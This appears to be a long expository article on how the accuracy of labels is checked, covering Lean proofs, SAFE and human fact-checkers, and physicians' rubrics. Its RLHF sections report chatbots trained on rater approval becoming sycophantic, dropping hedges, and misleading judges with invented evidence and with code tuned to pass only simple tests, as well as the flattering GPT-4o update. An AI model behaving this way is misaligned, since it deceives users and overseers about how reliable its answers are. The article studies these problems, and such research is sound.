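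People therefore still have to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original problem. This is usually far less work than refereeing the proof, because the statement is much shorter. But it depends on human judgment, and two readers can overlook the same mistake. On October 10, four days after OpenAI released its results, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

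Readers also have to check how much of a paper the formal proof covers. One group of OpenAI's results concerns the Mahler conjecture, which is about the volumes of convex shapes. Jiang and colleagues found that the Lean proofs covered selected geometric results but left out related inequalities about functions in the same papers.

The official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem allows several kinds of solution, and OpenAI's manuscript addressed two of them. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statements describe those two. In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it "apparently" settled and said it would take its time over the evaluation.

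Some projects now divide the work this way. Jiang and colleagues describe Prove2Me, where people focus on auditing the main theorem statements and AI agents prove the supporting results. In Palomar, a public registry of formal proofs, a program confirms that a proof matches its formal statement. An AI model compares that statement with a description in ordinary language, and its judgment is another label that can be wrong.

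A proof checker also can't establish whether a result is new. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human experts examined 700 problems that a database listed as open. They found solutions to 13, but eight of the solutions were already in the literature, so the human label "open" was out of date for those eight problems.

A proof that passes Lean can still be poorly written. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) collected 218 contributions to Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, that reviewers had sent back for revision before accepting. Six AI judges scored the earlier and later versions for quality, and preferred the accepted version between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time.

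## People and models checking factual claims

A grader can find an error in a proof by reading the proof, but someone checking a date of birth has to look for evidence elsewhere. The label's accuracy then depends on how long the checker searches, where they may look, and whether the claim is clear enough to be true or false.

### SAFE against paid annotators

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an automatic fact-checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. A language model splits a long answer into single claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It discards claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes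 a Google query and reads what comes back, five times by default, then decides whether the results support the claim.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human labels on about 16,000 claims. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two agreed 72% of the time, SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements, and it cost about one-twentieth as much as the human labelers. Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

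Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) collected the human labels for *FActScore* by paying freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check whether English Wikipedia supported each claim in biographies written by chatbots. Wei and colleagues judged the 100 disagreements themselves by searching the whole internet, as SAFE did. A freelancer who followed the instructions and marked a true claim "not supported" because Wikipedia didn't mention it was therefore counted as wrong. Wei and colleagues had also built SAFE, so outside judges would have been more convincing on borderline claims.

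The Wikipedia rule seems to have mattered a great deal. If the sample was typical, the freelancers were wrong on at least 76% of the disputed claims, which made up 28% of the total, and so on at least about 21% of all claims. Two freelancers with independent errors at that rate would agree on at most about 67% of claims. But when Min and colleagues had two freelancers check some of the biographies, the freelancers agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims. They must have shared most of their mistakes, as one would expect if the same rule caused them.

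Zhao and colleagues dropped the rule and let three annotators use the whole internet to label 786 claims from the same biography task. SAFE matched their majority label 84.5% of the time, although a newer underlying model could account for some of the increase. A simpler system matched it 89.3% of the time. That system checked Wikipedia first and ran a single Google search only if Wikipedia didn't support the claim.

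SAFE also makes mistakes before it searches. *VeriFact* (2025) found that 12.7% of the claims SAFE split off were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition, which can make a true statement false. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that Wei and colleagues had validated SAFE only on biographies, and that SAFE did less well on subjects with fewer named people and things.

### Labels that several models disputed

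Claims are easier to check when the evidence is provided with them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues examined four datasets in which people had marked whether a short text was consistent with a source passage. They gave 160 examples from each dataset to an ensemble of four language models, each with four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities. When the ensemble disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing the label or the ensemble's answer, then discussed their disagreements.

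Their verdicts divided the disputes as follows:

| Dataset | Examples in dispute | Label wrong | Ensemble wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 16.3% |

The experts sided with the ensemble in about 46% of the disputes. Assuming every undisputed label was correct, the original labels were right on about 87% of all examples and the ensemble on about 85%. The ensemble was therefore no more accurate than the original labelers, but its confidence helped identify their mistakes. When its confidence was above 95%, the label was wrong in over two-thirds of the disputes.

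Nahum and colleagues also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 400 of the examples. Their kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. These workers needed few qualifications, and those who labeled more examples did better, so the result is weak evidence about trained labelers. The two experts had a kappa of 0.49 on the disputed examples before discussion and 0.85 after it. Most changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a discrepancy that the other had missed. GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.71 across its four prompts, but this measures only the model's agreement with itself.

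GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% when measured against the corrected labels. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the datasets' original labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. It had probably learned some of the labelers' mistakes, which no longer counted as correct.

This way of correcting labels favors the ensemble. The experts reviewed only the cases where the ensemble disagreed with the label, so a correction could only move a label toward the ensemble's answer. However, GPT-4o was not in the ensemble and gained almost as much as GPT-4 did, so the improvement is probably mostly real.

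Nahum and colleagues had to call each disputed label right or wrong, but Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, also allowed for ambiguous examples. They ran four models on 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking tests. People then inspected 344 examples on which at least one model had contradicted the label with reasoning that three AI judges accepted. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

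In one ambiguous example, the article supported a statement about the "Red Devils" only if the reader knew that this is a nickname for Manchester United. A model recognized the nickname, but an annotator might not. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck, a small specialized fact-checking model, from second place to fifth.

### Short questions with one stored answer

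Ambiguity is also a problem in tests that seem to leave no room for it. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, such as an artist's date of birth. At least two people supplied a web reference for each answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They found many nearly identical questions, including 119 that asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and therefore suspected that the question writers had had the wrong incentives.

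After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions. They dropped 101 that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, and 44 more whose sources did not support the stored number to within 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempts, rose from 54.0 to 56.5. They then replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, and the score rose to 58.4 without removing any questions. For example, any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is now accepted for Lilongwe, because the city spans a range of longitudes.

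The 145 dropped questions are 12% of the 1,218, but that isn't SimpleQA's error rate, because Haas and colleagues had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong in the earlier steps. Selecting for such questions also selects for faulty answer keys, as happened in Humanity's Last Exam.

### Professional fact-checkers

Marcus pointed out that freelancers and crowd workers are a low standard to compare models against. Users of the social network X asked its chatbots to fact-check posts more than 1.5 million times between February and September 2025. Renault and colleagues compared one chatbot, Grok-3, with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok was about as good as another professional,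 but matching professionals who agree so little with one another is weak evidence of accuracy.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement over claims in AI-written answers about the news. Agreement among its fact-checkers, corrected for chance, was only 0.39. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the first fact-checkers had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. In one of them, an answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained.

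The 60% is an upper limit on the human errors in this group, because fact-checkers were instructed to mark ambiguous claims as true, and those who did so made no mistake. The other 40% or so were false alarms by the AI.

Models did worse when they had to reproduce the exact verdicts of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization that rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 of these claims. Because PolitiFact's verdict was the reference standard, a model could get the facts right and still be marked wrong for choosing the neighboring step on the scale.

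People can be more accurate than models on claims about recent events. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, a model working alone scored 78% on claims from before 2023, and the best of four groups of people, divided by education, scored 73%. On later claims, the best group stayed at about 73%, but the model fell to 71%, probably because it had seen less about those events in training.

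People can also be better than a model on the claims it finds hard. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared online raters with a search-based AI at checking 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, using labels from more careful human raters as the reference standard. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, a single rater 75.1%, and a majority vote of five or six ratings per sentence 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so many of their mistakes were shared.

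Jain and colleagues had the AI check each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common answer. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority label was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

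### Time, access and ambiguity

Lack of time probably explains some of the freelancers' errors in the SAFE comparison. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, which covers 10 to 16 minutes at the freelancers' hourly rates. Biographies averaged about 34 claims, so each claim got less than half a minute. SAFE takes 28 minutes to check one answer if it checks the claims one after another, and Seo and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per example.

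*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests time limits and fatigue as reasons an AI fact-checking agent matched the correct labels more often than human annotators did. An assertive tone can also sway annotators, and more time may not prevent this.

Jain and colleagues credit practice for their raters' improvement from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round of the experiment, but the raters had also slowed from about 25 sentences an hour to about 13. Higher pay can encourage this kind of care if it rewards accuracy or time spent. Paying more for each finished item could have the opposite effect.

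To confirm a true claim that Wikipedia left out, the freelancers needed permission to search elsewhere, and extra pay would not have helped. A tool that finds the right page can save a checker much of that searching. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because raters tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. In the later round, the passages no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. Such a tool therefore has to be retested as its users improve.

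Neither money nor search can settle an ambiguous claim. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts used the same research abstracts to judge each claim, and their agreement stayed low after several rounds of improving the task. Wilde and colleagues' fact-checkers disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two fact-checkers could read the same government statements and still disagree about whether they added up to "most".

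Clearer rules help with some of this. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying the sources that an answer cites, agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Their experts even agreed more about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than about whether a claim was true, probably because they had a detailed flowchart for neutrality. A rule for "most states" could specify how many governments must have made such a statement, but somebody would have to choose the number.

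## Raters who prefer confident wrong answers

Much of the human feedback that developers use to train chatbots comes from raters who read two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Raters do not have to fact-check the replies, so a wrong one can win because of its tone, its length or its agreement with the user.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a *reward model*, a program that reads a message and a reply and gives the reply a score. Raters provide choices rather than scores, so developers need a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *d* is reply A's score minus reply B's score, then

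P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95%. After each comparison, training raises the score of the reply the rater chose and lowers the score of the other. The changes are larger if the formula had predicted the opposite choice. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to predict the raters' choices as accurately as the reward model allows.

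The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages large changes from the chatbot's original behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the ideal result of this step, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

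### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

Suppose a question has two likely replies, a true one that admits some doubt and a false one that sounds certain. If raters choose independently, the chance that a majority picks the true reply depends heavily on which way the average rater leans:

| Number of raters | 55% of raters prefer the true reply | 45% of raters prefer the true reply |
|---|---|---|
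| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Each rater in the middle column is barely better than a coin flip, but the mistakes are random, so a large enough crowd is almost always right. A large crowd is almost always wrong in the last column because 55% of raters prefer the confident false reply.

Reward models usually learn from individual choices rather than majority votes, but the same thing happens. If raters who prefer the true reply 90% of the time click at random on a fifth of the comparisons, the true reply wins 82% of the time, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. It still has the higher score, so training favors it. If 55% of raters prefer the false reply, that reply leads by about 0.2, and collecting ten times as many ratings only measures the lead more precisely.

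A lead of 0.2 is small, but training can magnify it. If the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that it will give the false one 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20. A chatbot that originally gave the false reply only 1% of the time would reach about 7% at β = 10, so a model that already answers correctly almost every time has some protection.

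Developers can also have the chatbot write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. How much higher it scores then makes no difference. If half of all drafts are confident but false, and these always score slightly higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of five drafts is false 97% of the time.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

The 55% is only an illustration, and raters often do prefer the true reply. Several studies have looked for cases where they don't.

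Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. They gave several models hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative while writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the replies for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table gives the share of replies in which each group found a factual error:

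| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers would have concluded that telling a model to sound authoritative made it more accurate.

The researchers based their percentages on only about 60 replies per tone, and they knew what they were testing. The uncertain replies also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

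The instructions told the crowdworkers to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence for checking two replies for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

A separate group rated the replies' overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the replies seemed. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

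### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model used those features to predict the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

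Sharma and colleagues then wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. The workers had no internet access, because the researchers wanted to test how well people judge subjects they don't know. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, scored the persuasive false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45% of the time.

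Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one remedy. This should help with misconceptions that most raters recognize but worsen the problem for those that most raters share.

Newer data suggest that raters' general preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly replies in three preference datasets endorsed what the user had said. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Some of this preference is harmless, because users are often right.

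The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. Arena voters wrote the messages themselves, so they were often choosing between a reply that agreed with them and one that did not. Using different raters or a different task may therefore remove a bias that would remain if more of the same raters were added.

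Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. The penalty is meant for messages that contain a false belief, so developers have to know which beliefs are false to avoid penalizing agreement with true ones.

### Penalties for expressing doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that raters disliked expressions of doubt. They had expected to find that raters liked expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure it's". In four datasets used to train a public reward model, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than texts that stressed their certainty. Plain statements did slightly better than emphatically certain ones.

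The reward model preferred plain openings to hedged ones much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Reward models normally learn from full replies, so the scores for these fragments may exaggerate the penalty in practice. But the direction fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the GPT and LLaMA-2 models hedged more than they stressed certainty before RLHF, and did the reverse afterwards.

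Raters can be reasonable to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. A rater with no other evidence therefore has good reason to pick the confident answer. But a chatbot trained on such choices can raise its score by dropping the hedges without becoming more accurate, and users then lose a warning that an answer may be wrong.

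That warning helps users. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people played a trivia game with an AI helper that sounded certain when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. They correctly decided whether to rely on it 97% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested 210 people on messages about moves in a puzzle. Participants thought hedged messages were less likely to be correct, but the hedging helped them tell right moves from wrong ones. This benefit was not clear when the model's own measure of uncertainty determined where to hedge, so hedges have to be in the right places to help.

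People can ignore hedging when they have the correct answer in front of them. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges had reference answers for 100 questions, and expressions of doubt or certainty did not significantly affect their marks. The sample was small, but the result suggests that raters penalize doubt mainly when they cannot easily check the answer.

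### Training a model on human approval

These studies show what raters prefer, but not what happens to a model trained on those preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' answers before and after training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes with the passage to decide whether the choice was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program the model had written, and could run it on their own tests.

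Wen and colleagues used three kinds of reward. For the passage questions, one reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that students typically tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the following share of wrong answers:

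| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, untimed human judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all answers, right and wrong, rose by 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the models' accuracy barely changed. With the reward from untimed judgments, the share of people's verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. That is worse than chance, so adding more verdicts to a majority vote would have made the result worse, as in the last column of the table above.

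The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read but tended to pass the students' tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of human approval. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the flawed reward probably caused the misleading behavior.

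Both models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For a stronger model, giving the right answer might more often be the easiest way to win approval. But a stronger model might also produce more convincing arguments for a wrong answer when it can't find the right one.

The experiment gives partial evidence on several proposed remedies. Having the passage did not protect readers who had three minutes to judge. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, but still made more mistakes. Untimed judgments in training did not prevent the problem either. Nobody tested whether readers without a time limit would have recognized when the trained model's arguments were wrong. They might have, since the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time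 limit.

Paying readers for accuracy did not stop the trained models from fooling many of them, even though a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) likewise found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference when people checked labels suggested by an AI. The effort required to report an error did matter. People corrected fewer errors when they had to supply a correction for every label they marked wrong.

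A second model could also write a critique for the rater to read. Researchers have tested this on computer code, for example, but Wen and colleagues point out that most of these tests don't focus on errors a model has learned to make convincing.

### The GPT-4o update and public voting

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too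 much on short-term feedback".

Before OpenAI launched the update, a few expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but a small group of ordinary users liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. A larger trial would probably have confirmed that users liked it, because OpenAI would have asked them the same question. The update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much of the model's flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

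Public voting sites collect similar judgments on a much larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write a message, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes, which it turned into ratings with methods such as Bradley–Terry (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favoring a famous company, but voters still see the tone and layout of the replies.

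With so many votes, random error hardly affects the ratings, but shared preferences for style do. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes on a French site, Compar:IA, and stresses that such sites don't directly measure factual accuracy. The effects of formatting, length and language are hard to separate, since longer replies also tend to contain more lists and bold text. Chatbot Arena's ranking changed when its operators adjusted it for length and formatting. The adjustment couldn't show whether style had distracted voters or whether they had rightly valued a clear, thorough reply.

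In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged legal texts that the researchers had deliberately made better or worse. They identified the better text more reliably by comparing two texts than by scoring each against a rubric (a list of grading criteria), even though experts had written the rubrics. This held for annotators with different levels of experience. But about 66% of comparison's advantage over chance was associated with length. Better legal answers are often longer because they cover more exceptions, but a model trained on these choices could still learn to add words without covering more exceptions, since that is easier.

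### Whether AI judges have the same bias

Many developers now use AI judges in place of human raters, but AI judges can have the same biases or stronger ones. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, the AI judges marked answers down for expressing doubt, while the human judges who had the reference answers did not. A judge that learned from human preferences may keep penalizing hedges even where a person would check whether the answer was right.

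An AI judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that led an AI judge to favor sycophantic replies. They then trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed those values. Emphasizing them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. That effect is small given that the values were chosen because they were likely to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions. Rubrics are also easier to fix than the habits of thousands of raters, because a developer can rewrite and retest a rubric within days.

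### Tests that reward guessing

A chatbot can learn to sound certain even when every label is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way most tests are scored. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

If a test counts only correct answers, a model that knows 60 out of 100 answers and says "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. A model that knows the same 60 but guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right, scores 70, even though it gave 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam and Omni-MATH, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a reasonable answer containing invented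 facts.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a well-calibrated model does best by following the instruction. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the guesser in the example falls from 70 to 40 while the other model stays at 60. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering.

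Kalai and colleagues made a mathematical argument but did not train a model under this rule. Tests with similar penalties now exist, including the radiology exam RadLE 2.0 and the third round of First Proof, but the penalties apply only when a finished model takes the test. If its developer still trains it on the choices of raters who mark down doubt, the model will have learned to avoid admitting doubt, even where these tests reward it.

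## Physicians and other professionals judging and correcting AI work

Tone and length can sway a rater who picks the better of two replies. Rubrics are meant to limit this influence, and practitioners usually write the ones used in medicine and office work.

### Rubrics written by physicians

For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. For example, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking when the symptoms began, 4 for using plain language and −8 for recommending a harmful drug. A reply that does all of these except use plain language scores (10 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 40%.

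GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets. To check it, OpenAI had physicians make some of the same decisions. The physicians agreed with one another only about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of criterion, so even written criteria left a lot to judgment. In five of the test's seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' decisions better than the average physician did. GPT-4.1 is therefore a fair substitute for one more physician, but agreement with physicians doesn't show that its decisions are right.

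OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own replies. Those written without AI scored well below the models' replies. Other physicians tried to improve replies that models had written. They succeeded with replies from September 2024 models, but their versions of replies from April 2025 models scored no higher on the rubrics than the originals.

Physicians had written those rubrics, so the newest models were meeting physicians' own criteria more fully than physicians did. This can happen because listing what a good reply should mention is easier than mentioning it all in one reply, and because a long reply can meet more criteria than the short one a busy doctor would write. An improvement that no criterion covered, such as cutting a needless warning, would have earned the physicians no points. If the physicians who wrote a rubric shared a mistaken belief, a model that gave the correct answer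 would lose points for it.

### Doctors using a model that outscored them

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other physicians scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which group they came from.

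The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

GPT-4's score of 92% isn't the share of diagnoses it got right, because the final diagnosis earned at most 2 points and the other points were for the possible diagnoses, the findings and the next steps. A model can write such lists in seconds, while the physicians typically spent about nine minutes on a case. The researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on each case, so its lead over the physicians without AI, estimated at 16 percentage points, could be as small as 2 or as large as 30.

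Still, the physicians who had GPT-4 could presumably have scored higher by copying more of its answers. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, whereas nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used ChatGPT at most once. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not test these explanations. It adds that the result is compatible with a modest benefit, since the true effect of access to GPT-4 could lie anywhere between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 8.

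Another trial did find a benefit. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient's care in each of five cases. With access to GPT-4, they scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. The kind of task, the scoring or the extra time could explain why the trials' results differed.

### When a person improves on the AI

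*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and people using the AI. On average, people using the AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23).

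The outcome depended heavily on which one that was. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two of the experiments used the same interface and the same pool of participants, which makes them easy to compare. The table puts them next to the diagnosis trial:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People using AI |
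|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnostic cases (median rubric score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the person and the AI make independent errors and that the final answer is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. On the hotel reviews, exactly one of them is right about 48% of the time. To reach 69% accuracy overall, participants must have sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. On the birds, participants must have sided with the right one in about 86% of such cases, whereas always trusting themselves would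 have been right in 61%.

A reviewer who improves one model's work can therefore make a later model's work worse without becoming less skilled. The physicians' edits in HealthBench had stopped helping, which is partway between improving a model's work and making it worse.

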